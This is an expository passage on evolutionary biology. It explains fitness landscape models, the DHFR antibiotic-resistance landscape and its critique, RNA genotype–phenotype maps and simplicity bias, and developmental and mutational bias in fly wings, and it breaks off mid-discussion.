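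The Rough Mount Fuji model adds random variation to a smooth slope. The fitness of a genotype x is

F(x) = −c·d(x, x*) + η(x),

where d(x, x*) is the number of sites at which x differs from a favoured genotype x*, c is the steepness of the slope, and η(x) is a random number for each genotype. With c = 0 the landscape is a House of Cards, and with a steep enough slope it has a single peak at x*. Even a slight slope makes a great difference on long sequences. For any c above zero, the probability that a direct accessible path leads to the favoured genotype from the opposite one approaches 1 as L grows. Reducing ruggedness therefore improves access in this model, whereas in the NK model it can destroy it.

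### The DHFR landscape

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) measured the *folA* landscape that was later used to show how epistasis changes with the genetic background. The gene encodes dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), the enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. The team used the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to vary the nine bases that encode amino acids 26, 27 and 28. They grew the resulting bacteria together in six parallel cultures, at a dose of trimethoprim that halves growth, and sequenced the gene before and after. They calculated each variant's fitness from the change in its frequency. The results cover 261,382 variants, 99.7% of the possible total.

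About 93% of the variants grew so poorly that the team classed them as non-functional. The team analysed only the functional variants and the non-functional ones with at least one functional neighbour. The largest connected network of these variants contains 135,178 genotypes, about 18,000 of them functional.

This network has 514 peaks, of which 408 are less fit than the original enzyme. The team classed 74 of the others (14% of all peaks) as high peaks. All 74 have aspartate or glutamate, two chemically similar amino acids, at position 27. Bacteria at the high peaks that the simulated populations reached are at least 100 times as resistant to trimethoprim as the original strain.

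Papkou and colleagues then simulated a million adaptive walks from random genotypes in the network, and 76.5% ended at a high peak. These walks took 5.6 mutations on average. In a more detailed simulation, in which variants competed within a population, 73.1% of 2,600 populations reached a high peak.

So many walks end at high peaks because these peaks have very large basins. The median basin size is 69% of the network for high peaks but only 28 genotypes for low ones. On average, two high peaks share about 90% of the genotypes in their basins, and nearly half of all genotypes in the network have accessible paths to all 74 high peaks. The genetic code contributes to this overlap, because a single DNA change can turn aspartate into glutamate. The basins of the 43 peaks with cysteine at position 27 share an average of only 1.6% of their genotypes with those of the high peaks.

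The team ran 1,000 walks from each of 1,000 random starting genotypes to find out how much chance matters. Walks from the same start reached a median of 31 different high peaks. On average, 36% of the walks from a given start reached the most common one. From 209 of the starts, no walk reached a high peak.

These figures are enough to estimate repeatability at several levels, if the second set of walks reached high peaks as often as the first.

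| What two walks from the same start have in common | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both end at high peaks, with aspartate or glutamate at position 27 | About 75% |
| Both end at high peaks, with the same amino acid at position 27 | At least 37% |
| Both end at the same high peak | Between 19% and 36% |

The first estimate follows from the fact that 79.1% of starts allowed success and 76.5% of walks succeeded. Nearly every walk from those starts must have reached a high peak, so two walks from the same start both succeed almost as often as a single walk does. The second follows because two walks match at least half the time when only two outcomes are possible. For the third, the chance of a match is at most the share of walks that reach the most common peak, and at least the square of that share. The share averages 36% across starts with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which makes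 its average square 19%, so the average chance of a match is between 19% and 36%.

A population's starting point mostly determines whether it reaches a high peak, but chance strongly affects which one. Separate populations are much more likely to share high fitness and an acidic amino acid at position 27 than to share the same full genotype.

Populations that all did well on trimethoprim could evolve in different directions on a chemically modified form of the drug, depending on which peak they had reached. Glutamate at position 27 and threonine at position 26 also give resistance to the modified form, but arginine at position 28 does not. Glutamate occurs at 34 of the high peaks, threonine at 15 and arginine at one.

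The fitness values come from living bacteria, but the evolution was simulated. The measurements also had little power to detect fitness differences below 5%, and about 11% of neighbouring genotypes differ by less than that. When Papkou and colleagues treated these small differences as neutral, the simulated walks became longer but still reached the high peaks.

### How far the DHFR result extends

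Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, repeated the DHFR simulation and obtained almost the same success rate, 76.4%. They then simulated walks on six experimental landscapes: the full DHFR data, a sequence that controls protein production in *E. coli*, a yeast RNA gene, the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein, a sea-anemone fluorescent protein and an antibody-binding bacterial protein. The probability of reaching the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. It always exceeded 14%, so walks reached high peaks more often than they would if every peak were equally likely, but the advantage was sometimes modest. Several of the landscapes use a measured property, such as brightness or binding strength, in place of fitness.

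Part of Li and Zhang's criticism is that the network Papkou and colleagues analysed leaves out almost half of the measured genotypes. All but a few of these are non-functional variants with no functional neighbours. With every measured genotype included, the landscape has 4,055 peaks instead of 514, and 69.1% of walks reach the top 14%.

The two success rates are not directly comparable, however. The top 14% of peaks in the full landscape comprises 567 peaks. These must include all 514 peaks of the smaller network, because those are functional variants and nearly all the extra peaks are non-functional variants with lower fitness. A walk can therefore count as a success in the full landscape even if it ends at a peak less fit than the original enzyme. Measurement error may also have created many of the extra peaks, since the non-functional variants have about the same range of fitness as genes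 that cannot produce a working enzyme. Using the full landscape avoids having to choose which genotypes to leave out, but it probably exaggerates ruggedness.

Li and Zhang's stronger objection is to the claim that the smaller network has about as many peaks as a random landscape. Papkou and colleagues had multiplied the number of functional variants by 1/28, which gives 644 peaks, not far above the actual 514. But the factor 1/28 is based on the assumption that the fitnesses of a genotype and its 27 neighbours come from the same distribution. A functional variant is always fitter than its non-functional neighbours, so it is a peak if it is also fitter than its functional ones, and the chance of that is higher than 1 in 28. Krug and Oros repeated the calculation assuming that most functional variants have 27 functional neighbours, but the number of links in the network implies an average of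 about 18.

When Li and Zhang shuffled the fitness values among only the functional variants, they got an average of 1,487 peaks. The real network has about 35% as many. When they shuffled the values among all genotypes in the network, they got 5,913 peaks, and the real network has less than 9% as many. By either comparison, the real network is well short of maximally rugged. Rough Mount Fuji landscapes of about the same size and ruggedness generally had even higher success rates, so the DHFR success rate is not surprising.

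Papkou and colleagues had linked the high success rate to the tendency of higher peaks to have larger basins. Li and Zhang found a correlation between peak height and basin size in all six landscapes, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.97. The correlation was strongest for the fluorescent protein, which had the lowest success rate. The coefficients don't measure how much larger the basins of higher peaks are, or how many walks from those basins end at a lower peak instead.

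In simulations of Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, ruggedness affected success far more than the correlation did. The probability of reaching the top 14% of peaks fell from 96.3% to 26.4% as the random part of fitness increased. On House of Cards landscapes, it stayed at about 25% for every sequence length from five to ten sites. The proportion of genotypes that are peaks is therefore informative when landscapes share the same basic structure, but less reliable across different kinds of landscape, as the contrast between the NK and Rough Mount Fuji models shows.

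### Measuring how high populations climb

Srivastava and colleagues argue that a measure of navigability should depend on where populations actually end up. They propose navigational ruggedness,

R_N = 1 − Σ P_reach(peak) × f_rel(peak),

where P_reach is the probability that a population ends at a given peak, f_rel is the fitness of that peak divided by the fitness of the highest one, and the sum runs over all peaks. If populations end at the highest peak 90% of the time and otherwise at one with 60% of its fitness, R_N is 1 − (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.04. A low value means that populations usually climb close to the maximum.

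Peak counts don't measure how high the peaks are or how likely walks are to reach them. Basin sizes don't measure how likely a walk from each genotype in the basin is to reach the peak, since a genotype counts even if only one walk in a thousand gets there. The number of paths can mislead in the same way. In 2023, Srivastava, Rozhoňová and Payne found that Rough Mount Fuji landscapes with more letters per site had more accessible paths to the highest peak. But the number of paths to other peaks grew faster, so a smaller share of all accessible paths from the opposite genotypes led to the highest one.

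Srivastava and colleagues compared the measures on simulated landscapes with four sites and four letters per site. In most of the models, the number of peaks and the size of the highest peak's basin were each at most weakly correlated with navigational ruggedness. They also built landscapes where fitness alternates between high and low with each step away from a reference genotype. These have many low peaks with large basins, so the average peak height makes them look easier to navigate than they are.

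Navigational ruggedness (R_N) also has limitations, because it depends on the rule for choosing each step and on the scale of fitness. When Srivastava and colleagues increased the number of letters per site in House of Cards landscapes, R_N rose if fitness values came from a normal distribution but fell if they came from a uniform one.

R_N also measures the fitness that populations reach, not whether they reach the same genotype. If a landscape has ten equally high peaks and a population is equally likely to reach each of them, R_N is 0, the best possible value, but the repeatability of the genotype is only 0.1. If every population ends at the same peak with half the maximum fitness, R_N is 0.5 and repeatability is 1. In the DHFR simulations, which show a milder form of the first pattern, most populations reach high fitness but at many different genotypes.

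### Why rugged landscapes can be easy to climb

One possible explanation is universal negative epistasis, the strong form of diminishing returns. Under this condition, adding mutations to a genotype helps it less, or harms it more, than adding them to a genotype that has only some of the same mutations. Krug and Oros prove that if the pairwise epistasis e is never positive in any genetic background, the condition also holds for larger sets of mutations.

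They argue that this makes peaks accessible. Suppose that ABC, a genotype with mutations A, B and C, is a peak. Adding B to AC must then raise fitness, since it leads to the peak. Under universal negative epistasis, adding B to A alone must raise fitness at least as much. The same reasoning applies to every missing mutation, so a population with any subset of A, B and C can gain the rest in any order, with fitness rising at each step. A population with extra mutations can likewise reach the peak by losing them. If D lowers the fitness of ABC, it is at least as harmful in a genotype with further mutations, so losing it there raises fitness.

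If a peak has n of the L possible mutations, its basin therefore includes at least 2ⁿ + 2^(L−n) − 2 other genotypes, all with accessible paths to it. The genotype with no mutations and the genotype with all L mutations are each in the basin of every peak, unless they are peaks themselves.

This condition can arise when fitness depends on a single trait with an intermediate optimum. Suppose that eight mutations each raise a trait by the same amount, and that a genotype with n of them has fitness −(n − 4)². The 70 genotypes with exactly four mutations are then all peaks, whereas a House of Cards landscape of the same size has about 28 peaks on average. All 70 peaks are equally high, so every adaptive walk reaches the maximum fitness. Walks from the unmutated genotype are equally likely to end at any of them, so the repeatability of the genotype is 1/70, while the repeatability of the trait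 is 1. If the mutations have unequal effects, the peaks can also differ in height.

Nobody has shown that universal negative epistasis explains the DHFR landscape. The proof applies to sequences with two possible letters per site, whereas DNA has four. Krug and Oros also describe a model of antibiotic resistance in which every peak is accessible in the same way, because each mutation increases resistance but slows growth when the drug is absent. Papkou and colleagues found that their data did not fit such a trade-off.

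In *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability*, Schulz, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose a different explanation, in which a few sites strongly change the effects of mutations at many others. They varied ten sites in an antibody against SARS-CoV-2 and measured how stably all 1,024 combinations folded. A mutation at site 53 changed the effects of nearly all the other mutations. It made the landscape more rugged overall but could also make the fittest genotype easier to reach. They argue that the extra ruggedness redirects populations towards the highest peak instead of trapping them elsewhere.

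If a hotspot directs most populations to a single peak, it could make both high fitness and the final genotype repeatable. Universal negative epistasis can instead leave many peaks within reach of the same starting genotype.

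## Neutral networks and the frequency of phenotypes

Most of the landscapes described so far give each genotype its own fitness. In organisms, selection acts on phenotypes, and many genotypes can produce the same phenotype. The rule that links the two, called the genotype–phenotype map, can make a phenotype highly repeatable even when the genotype behind it almost never repeats.

### Many sequences, one shape

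Biologists have studied these maps most closely in RNA. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of base, A, C, G and U, which folds back on itself so that some bases pair up. The pattern of pairs is the molecule's secondary structure, or shape. Standard software can predict the lowest-energy shape from the sequence alone, so researchers can treat the sequence as the genotype and the shape as the phenotype. In *The arrival of the frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) folded all of the roughly 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 bases and found only 11,219 shapes, an average of about 98 million sequences per shape.

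A neutral network is a set of genotypes that share a phenotype and are connected by single mutations. One shape can have several separate networks. Turning a G–C pair into a C–G pair, for example, takes two mutations, and the first breaks the pair. The largest network of the third most common 20-base shape contains 460,557,583 sequences.

The robustness of a genotype is the fraction of its neighbours that have the same phenotype, and the robustness of a phenotype is the average over all its genotypes. Evolvability is the number of other phenotypes one mutation away, counted either from a single genotype or from a whole network.

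*Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* (Srivastava, Louis and Martin, 2026) uses an artificial map that shows how these quantities are related. Each genotype is a string of 12 letters, each 0, 1 or 2. The letter 2 means "stop", and the phenotype is everything before the first 2. The letters after the first 2 can therefore mutate without changing the phenotype. The table compares the phenotype 01 with any phenotype ten letters long.

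| | Phenotype 01 | A ten-letter phenotype |
|---|---|---|
| Genotypes | 19,683 | 3 |
| Robustness | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Evolvability of one genotype | At most 6 | At most 22 |
| Evolvability of the whole network | 1,026 | 22 |

A single genotype for 01 has few other phenotypes among its neighbours, because 18 of its 24 neighbours also produce 01. The network as a whole has far more, because when the stop mutates, the letters after it become part of the phenotype, and those letters differ between genotypes. Robustness therefore lowers the evolvability of a genotype but raises that of a phenotype. Each extra free letter triples the number of genotypes and adds 1/12 to robustness, so robustness rises with the logarithm of a phenotype's frequency.

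In *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*, Greenbury and Ahnert (2015) list the same relationships for RNA. They propose that these relationships arise in many biological maps because some parts of a sequence affect the phenotype more directly than others.

The frequencies of real phenotypes are even more unequal. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* (Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 10¹⁰ times as many sequences fold into the most common 20-base RNA shape as into the rarest. For 100 bases, the estimated ratio is over 10⁵⁰.

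### Scattered genotypes and shared phenotypes

Neutral networks make genotypes less repeatable. In a population of N individuals, a neutral mutation has a 1/N chance of spreading to the whole population by drift, but larger populations produce proportionally more such mutations. The two effects cancel, so if mutations are rare, a neutral mutation spreads every 1/(Lμρ) generations on average, whatever the population size. Here L is the length of the sequence, μ the mutation rate per base and ρ the robustness. With 20 bases, a mutation rate of 10⁻⁵ and a robustness of 0.5, this happens about once every 10,000 generations.

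In the long run, such a population spends about equal time at every sequence in its network. Two populations that drift separately on the network of 460,557,583 sequences then have a one in 460 million chance of sharing the same sequence at a given moment, even though they have the same shape.

Unequal frequencies, by contrast, make populations more likely to discover the same phenotype first. Schaper and Louis built an artificial map in which a population starts on one large network and can discover 57 other phenotypes, each 1.2 times as common as the next. If a phenotype's chance of appearing first is proportional to its frequency, two populations discover the same one first with a probability of about 1/11, compared with 1/57 if all the phenotypes were equally common.

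### The arrival of the frequent

Selection cannot favour a phenotype until a mutation produces it. Suppose that all N individuals have phenotype q, and that a fraction φ of mutations from q produce phenotype p. The population produces about NLμ mutations per generation, so p arises NLμφ times per generation on average. The median wait until it first appears is

T = ln 2/(NLμφ).

If there are 100 mutations per generation and one in 100,000 produces phenotype p, the median wait for p to first appear is about 690 generations. For a phenotype produced 1,000 times less often, it is about 690,000 generations.

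The formula applies when the population is varied enough to sample much of its network at once. If mutations are so rare that all individuals usually have the same genotype, they also have the same neighbours, so adding individuals doesn't speed up the search. The population must first drift to a genotype next to p. Schaper and Louis show that in this case the wait doesn't depend on N in a large population, but is still inversely proportional to φ.

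A common phenotype can therefore take over before a fitter but rarer one appears, an effect Schaper and Louis call the "arrival of the frequent". A mutant with a small advantage s has a probability of about 2s of escaping chance loss and spreading, so successful mutants arise at a rate roughly proportional to φ × s. By this rule, a phenotype that arises 1,000 times less often needs 1,000 times the advantage to be equally likely to take over first.

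In simulations of 12-base RNA, a population of 1,000 started on a neutral network of 1,932 sequences, with two fitter shapes reachable by mutation. The first shape arose from 6.7% of mutations and the second from 0.15%, about 45 times less often. No single mutation led from one to the other, so each was a separate peak. The first shape was much more likely to take over, even when the second was much fitter.

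Repeated mutation strengthened the effect. At low mutation rates, a population stays at one sequence for much longer than it takes to produce all the neighbouring sequences. If any of these neighbours has the common shape, that shape arises many times in quick succession, and each new mutant gives it another chance to spread.

Higher mutation rates made the rare shape more likely to appear, but they also put it at a disadvantage. It was less robust, so more of its offspring lost the shape through further mutations. Biologists call this second effect "survival of the flattest". It requires both phenotypes to be present and competing, whereas the arrival of the frequent can exclude a phenotype that never appears.

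Schaper and Louis also simulated 100 individuals on the large 20-base network for 2 billion generations. Single mutations from sequences on that network can produce 8,638 other shapes, and the population found 4,933 of them. The most common appeared within about 1,000 generations, but finding them all would take an estimated 10¹³ generations or more.

Waiting times were longer than the basic theory suggests, because neighbouring sequences tend to be surrounded by similar shapes. A shape's overall frequency was also an imperfect guide to whether it could be reached from the network, since another 2,580 shapes, some of them common, had no sequences adjacent to it. Shapes with almost the same φ could differ about tenfold in waiting time.

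### The shapes found in nature

Non-coding RNAs, which do work in the cell instead of carrying instructions for proteins, provide a test outside simulations. Dingle and colleagues summarise a 2015 study that compared natural RNAs of 20 to 126 bases with two artificial samples. The first consisted of randomly chosen sequences, so common shapes dominated it. The second consisted of randomly chosen shapes, each equally likely to be picked. The natural RNAs closely resembled the first sample in robustness, number of helices and number of sequences per shape, but differed greatly from the second.

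In 2021, Dingle and colleagues compared the frequencies of individual shapes. An exact shape rarely occurs twice in the databases, so they grouped shapes by their main features and ignored details such as loop length. At each of six lengths from 40 to 126 bases, they folded 1 to 5 million random sequences. These samples contained 224 of the 225 grouped shapes that occur in nature. At 126 bases, a million random sequences produced all 68 natural shapes, although about 10¹² grouped shapes are possible.

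A shape's frequency in the random samples also predicted its frequency in nature. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the two was 0.86 to 0.95, depending on length.

Natural selection could also explain which RNA shapes are common in nature, because an RNA's shape affects its function. But selection alone would have to favour shapes in nearly the same proportions as random sequences produce them. Dingle and colleagues argue that mutation mostly determines which shapes are available, and that once a shape is good enough, selection mainly refines the sequence. The match between natural and random frequencies doesn't show how strongly selection acted on shape, because it could also arise if many shapes served equally well.

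Some of the agreement could come from the data or the methods. The team removed repeated sequences, but related sequences can still count separately. They also used the same software to predict the shapes of natural and random sequences, so both sets may contain the same errors. However, they found similar patterns in a second database, where shapes are inferred by comparing related sequences.

The standard map also gives each sequence only one shape, but a real sequence can fold in several ways (García-Galindo, Ahnert and Martin, 2023, *The non-deterministic genotype–phenotype map of RNA secondary structure*). Including alternative folds of similar energy did not change the main result of Dingle and colleagues. The agreement is weaker in finer detail. *Random and Natural Non-Coding RNA Have Similar Structural Motif Patterns* reports differences in the numbers of bulges, loops and bonds.

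Laboratory selection gives further, indirect evidence. In an approach called SELEX, researchers start with a pool of random RNA sequences and repeatedly select those that perform a chosen task. Such experiments can arrive at the same structures repeatedly. One example is the hammerhead ribozyme, a self-cutting RNA that also evolved more than once in nature. Dingle and colleagues suggest that selection explains why the function evolves, while the unequal frequencies of structures explain why the same structure performs it. This hypothesis assumes that other structures could do the same job. Dingle and colleagues also expect that replaying evolution would produce broadly the same set of RNA shapes.

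### Why common phenotypes tend to be simple

In the artificial map with the stop letter, a phenotype of k letters has a frequency of 1/3^(k+1), because the genotype must match those letters and the stop. Longer phenotypes are therefore rarer. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) argue that many biological maps have a similar bias towards phenotypes with short descriptions.

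"Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution" compares a genome to a computer program typed at random. On a keyboard with M keys, the chance of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits is 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰. But if the string repeats 01, a 21-character program can print it, and the chance of typing that program is 1/M²¹. Symmetric structures also repeat their parts, so they too need fewer instructions.

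Algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of the shortest description of an object, makes this precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can calculate it exactly, so researchers use an approximation, K̃, such as the size of the output after compression. The probability P(p) that a random genotype produces phenotype p then satisfies

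P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(p) − b),

where a and b are constants for the map. The result requires a map with far more genotypes than phenotypes and with rules that are themselves simple.

Johnston and colleagues illustrate the bound for protein assemblies with a = 0.75 and b = 0. A phenotype of complexity 4 then has a probability of at most 1/8, and one of complexity 20 at most 1/32,768. The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple phenotype can also be rare. But random genotypes mostly produce phenotypes whose probability is close to the bound.

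Their clearest demonstration uses polyominoes, flat shapes that assemble from square tiles. The genome specifies which tile edges stick together. In their simulations, all 13,079,255 shapes with 16 tiles had the same, maximum fitness, so selection could not favor one over another. Only 17 of these shapes look the same after a quarter turn, but they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over populations.

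If 17 shapes account for 30% of outcomes, the probability that two runs produce the same shape is at least 0.3²/17, or about 1 in 190. If all 16-tile shapes were equally likely, it would be 1 in 13 million.

Real protein complexes show a similar pattern. In a set of about 34,000 complexes, the common arrangements of six subunits need few kinds of contact between proteins and are much more symmetric than the full range of possible arrangements. Johnston and colleagues found the same bias in RNA. Of about 3 million possible shapes for 30 bases, only 17,603 appear in the database they used, and most of these are simple.

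They also varied 156 parameters in a model of the yeast cell cycle. The normal behaviour of one key protein complex was both the simplest and the most common result. This is weaker evidence, because they chose each parameter from a range around its normal value, which may have favoured normal behaviour.

Selection can act alongside the bias towards simplicity. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), the same team accept that asymmetry can be useful, as it may be in brains, and that complex structures are widespread. They expect early forms to be simpler than later ones, because evolution needs time to find rarer variants. They also acknowledge that the bias may be weak for traits that many genes affect. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* extends the finding to biomorphs, computer-drawn figures that Richard Dawkins designed as a simple model of how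 bodies develop. Neural networks show a related bias.

### Peaks made of whole networks

Selection adds fitness to the map. In the simplest case, each phenotype receives a random fitness, independent of the others. A neutral network then forms a peak if its phenotype is fitter than every phenotype one mutation away. Srivastava, Louis and Martin apply the House of Cards argument to the ε + 1 fitness values of the network and its neighbouring phenotypes, where ε is the network's evolvability. The probability that the network is a peak is therefore

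P(peak) = 1/(ε + 1).

A network with one neighbouring phenotype is a peak half the time, and a network with 99 is a peak 1% of the time. For the large 20-base RNA network, with 8,638 neighbouring shapes, the probability is 1 in 8,639.

The size of a network affects its chance of being a peak only through its evolvability, the number of other phenotypes that surround it. In the map with the stop letter, the network for 01 has a 1 in 1,027 chance of being a peak. Srivastava, Louis and Martin also examined a version in which the first stop cannot mutate and no new stop can appear before it. The network for 01 still has 19,683 genotypes in this version, but only two phenotypes, 00 and 11, surround it, so its chance of being a peak is 1 in 3.

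This comparison also shows that epistasis can make a landscape smoother. In the original map, the effect of mutating the stop depends on the letters after it, and this dependence gives the network most of its neighbouring phenotypes. But other forms of epistasis can split a network into smaller pieces with fewer neighbours, which makes peaks more likely.

Networks with high evolvability are rarely fitness peaks, but those that are peaks tend to have high fitness. If fitness is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average fitness of a peak with ε neighbouring phenotypes is (ε + 1)/(ε + 2), which is 0.67 for one neighbouring phenotype and 0.99 for 99.

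Srivastava, Louis and Martin tested the formula on nine maps, with 1,000 random fitness assignments for each. The formula accurately gave the average number of peaks. With each network weighted by its size, it also gave the average share of genotypes on peaks. The two measures can differ greatly. Simplified models of protein folding had many peaks, but most were tiny, so few genotypes belonged to them.

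In their simulated adaptive walks, populations ended at low peaks less often than expected from the number of such peaks. Low peaks tend to have few neighbouring phenotypes and few genotypes. Either could make them harder to find, but the team did not separate the two causes. Populations that all reach the same peak may still end with different genotypes, because the peak can be a network of many millions of sequences.

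### Ways around valleys

A drawing of a landscape has only two horizontal directions, so a valley can completely separate two peaks. A real sequence can change in many more directions; a 20-base RNA, for example, has 60 neighbours. This leaves room for detours around valleys, like those in the House of Cards model. Biologists call these detours high-dimensional bypasses.

A population can drift along a neutral network without losing fitness until a fitter phenotype comes within reach. Suppose that 1% of the sequences in a network have a fitter neighbour. If each neutral step led to an independent set of neighbours, a population that visited 500 sequences would have a better than 99% chance of finding a sequence with a fitter neighbour. The search takes longer in practice because nearby sequences have similar neighbours.

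In 2022, researchers tested this by assigning random fitness values to the phenotypes in several RNA and protein models. They searched for a path from one phenotype to the fittest along which fitness never fell. For natural RNA shapes of 20 to 40 bases, they found one in nearly every search they completed. When they ruled out neutral steps, the share fell to between 27% and 63%, depending on length. Beyond 30 bases, they had to abandon a growing share of searches.

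The detours also depended on the rest of the map. When some sites were prevented from mutating, far fewer searches succeeded in the smaller models. In two protein-folding models, where most sequences have no stable fold, at most 1.3% of searches succeeded.

Srivastava, Louis and Martin estimated how many neighbouring phenotypes a network needs before such paths become likely. With 10,000 phenotypes, their formula gives less than a 10% chance of a path to the fittest phenotype if each network touches fewer than about seven others. Meeting this threshold doesn't guarantee a path. The formula assumes that every network has the same evolvability and is equally likely to touch any other.

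Even if a path exists, a population may not follow it. In the 2022 study, about 30% of the simulated populations with varied genotypes reached the fittest shape for 20-base RNA, and almost none did for 40-base RNA. Fitness was random in those simulations. When similar shapes had similar fitness instead, every completed run reached the fittest shape. Real landscapes probably lie between these two cases, but nobody knows where, because fitness is hard to measure and changes with the environment.

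### Populations stuck on plateaus

A large neutral network can also delay adaptation. If only a tiny fraction of its genotypes have a fitter neighbour, a population can drift for a very long time without finding one. Biologists call such a network an entropic trap. According to Srivastava and colleagues, these traps are easier to escape than local peaks, since the population doesn't have to lose fitness to leave.

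In 2024, Srivastava found both kinds of trap in simulations of biomorphs. On average, 68% of adaptive walks ended at a local peak. She counted the other 32%, which were still moving after a million steps, as caught in an entropic trap. Very few walks reached the target phenotype, although accessible paths to it usually existed. One reason may be the bias towards simple figures. Another may be that each mutation could change a gene by only one unit, which left fewer alternative paths.

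Evolution can look highly repeatable when populations are in an entropic trap and an experiment compares only their phenotypes. Populations drifting on the same plateau keep the same phenotype while their genotypes diverge, even though a fitter phenotype exists. A longer experiment could give a different result, because some populations would escape before others.

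## Developmental and mutational bias

The way RNA folds makes some shapes arise far more often than others. Animals and plants also produce some variants more often than others, because of mutational and developmental bias. Mutational bias means that some changes to DNA occur more often than others. Developmental bias means that development, the process by which a fertilised egg becomes an adult, turns random mutations into some variants much more often than others. Either bias can steer separate populations towards the same outcome, because selection can act only on variants that have arisen.

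### Forms that cannot arise and forms that rarely do

*Developmental Constraints and Evolution* (John Maynard Smith and eight colleagues, 1985) defined a developmental constraint as a bias in the variants that development produces, or a limit on how much they vary, caused by the structure or workings of the developmental system. The definition covers both forms that development cannot produce and forms that it rarely produces. No strength of selection will lead to the first kind, but the second may evolve given a larger population or more time.

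The genetic code shows, on a small scale, the difference between changes that cannot arise in one step and changes that are only less likely. Cells read DNA in groups of three bases called codons, 61 of which specify one of 20 amino acids. Each of these codons could switch to any of the 19 other amino acids, which gives 61 × 19 = 1,159 conceivable changes. A change to a single base can produce only 354 of them, according to Cano, Rozhoňová and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias shapes the spectrum of adaptive substitutions*. The other 805 require more than one base change. The 354 are not equally likely either. In the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, the most common type of base change occurs 14.7 times as often as the rarest.

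A form can also be missing because selection removes it whenever it appears, which can look the same in nature as a developmental constraint. *Morphological constraints in hymenopteran forewings limit flight efficiency optimization* reports that the forewings of bees, wasps and their relatives fill only part of the range of possible shapes. Their shapes are neither the most efficient for flight nor inefficient, and the paper concludes that development and ancestry limit them alongside function. But this conclusion rests on the wings of existing species, which selection has already filtered. To measure developmental bias, a biologist must disturb development, or wait for mutations to do so, and record the results before selection acts on them.

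### The response equation

Many traits, such as body size and wing shape, vary continuously and depend on many genes. Biologists predict how the averages of such traits respond to selection with the equation

Δz = Gβ.

Here Δz is the change in the average traits over one generation. The selection gradient, β, states how steeply relative fitness rises with each trait when the others stay the same. G is a matrix of genetic variances and covariances. Two traits have a positive covariance if the genes that increase one tend to increase the other. For two traits, the equation becomes

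Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂
Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂.

Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8.

| Selection favours | β | Δz |
|---|---|---|
| An increase in the first trait only | (1, 0) | (1, 0.8) |
| An increase in both traits | (1, 1) | (1.8, 1.8) |
| An increase in the first and a decrease in the second | (1, −1) | (0.2, −0.2) |

Selection to increase the first trait alone also raises the second, because many of the same genes affect both. With a genetic variance of 1 for each trait and a covariance of 0.8, selection to raise the first trait and lower the second changes the first by only 1 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.2. This is a ninth of the response when selection favours an increase in both. If the covariance were 1, the response to opposite selection would be zero, and the population could not separate the two traits using its existing variation.

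Covariance between traits can make populations evolve in similar directions even under different selection. With two traits, selection on the first alone acts at right angles to selection on the second alone, but the responses, (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), differ in direction by only about 13 degrees.

However, covariance need not change where a population ends up. Suppose the traits start at (0, 0), the only fitness peak is at (1, 0), and the selection gradient is always a tenth of the remaining distance to the peak. After 10 generations, the trait averages are (0.52, 0.34), so the second trait has risen even though its best value is 0. After 100 generations, they are (0.93, 0.07), and the population continues towards the peak. G reshapes each uphill step, much as some training methods reshape a step of gradient descent. This bends the path and slows its last part, but such a bias changes the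 destination only if the detour brings the population close to another peak. The calculation assumes that G stays constant, which becomes less reliable over longer periods.

### Fly wings

G reflects past selection as well as mutation, so Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017), in *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, measured the effects of new mutations separately. They located 12 points where veins meet on each of more than 50,000 wings from fruit flies and their relatives, the family Drosophilidae, and summarised the positions as wing size and 20 aspects of shape. They compared the variation that mutation produced in two inbred genotypes of *Drosophila melanogaster*, the genetic variation within one population from Florida, and the differences among 112 species that had diverged over at least 40 million years.

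Species differed most in the directions of shape change where mutation produced the most variation. The slope of divergence against mutational variance was 1.02 on logarithmic scales, so a direction with ten times the mutational variance had about ten times the divergence. Mutational variance accounted for 92% of the variation in divergence among directions. When the flies carried the mutations in only one of their two gene copies, the slope was 0.78 and mutational variance accounted for 67% of the variation in divergence.

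A bias of this kind predicts that species will differ a lot in the features that mutation often changes and little in those it rarely changes. The rarely changed features are therefore more repeatable, but separate species did not necessarily evolve the same wing.

The slow pace of wing evolution is harder to explain. On average, a million years of evolution, or roughly ten million fly generations, produced only as much variation as 187 generations of mutation. Wings evolved at less than a ten-thousandth of the rate expected from drift alone. Artificial selection can change wing shape substantially within tens of generations, so a shortage of variation can't explain the slow pace.

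Simple models of constraint don't explain both the slope and the slow pace of evolution. Under drift alone, divergence is proportional to mutational variance, so the slope is 1, but the predicted amount of evolution is far too large. If selection pushes species in random directions, each change is proportional to the genetic variance, according to the response equation. The variance among species then depends on the square of the genetic variance, and the slope is 2. If species closely follow slowly moving optima, their differences depend on the optima and the slope is near 0. Houle and colleagues concluded that no available model readily explained all their results.

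In *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, Rohner and Berger (2023) tested the pattern in another family, the black scavenger flies. They measured developmental bias using the differences between a fly's left and right wings. Both wings have the same genes and environment, so these differences show which shapes small accidents of development tend to produce. They photographed the wings of 87 males of the species *Sepsis punctum* and measured each wing twice to allow for measurement error.

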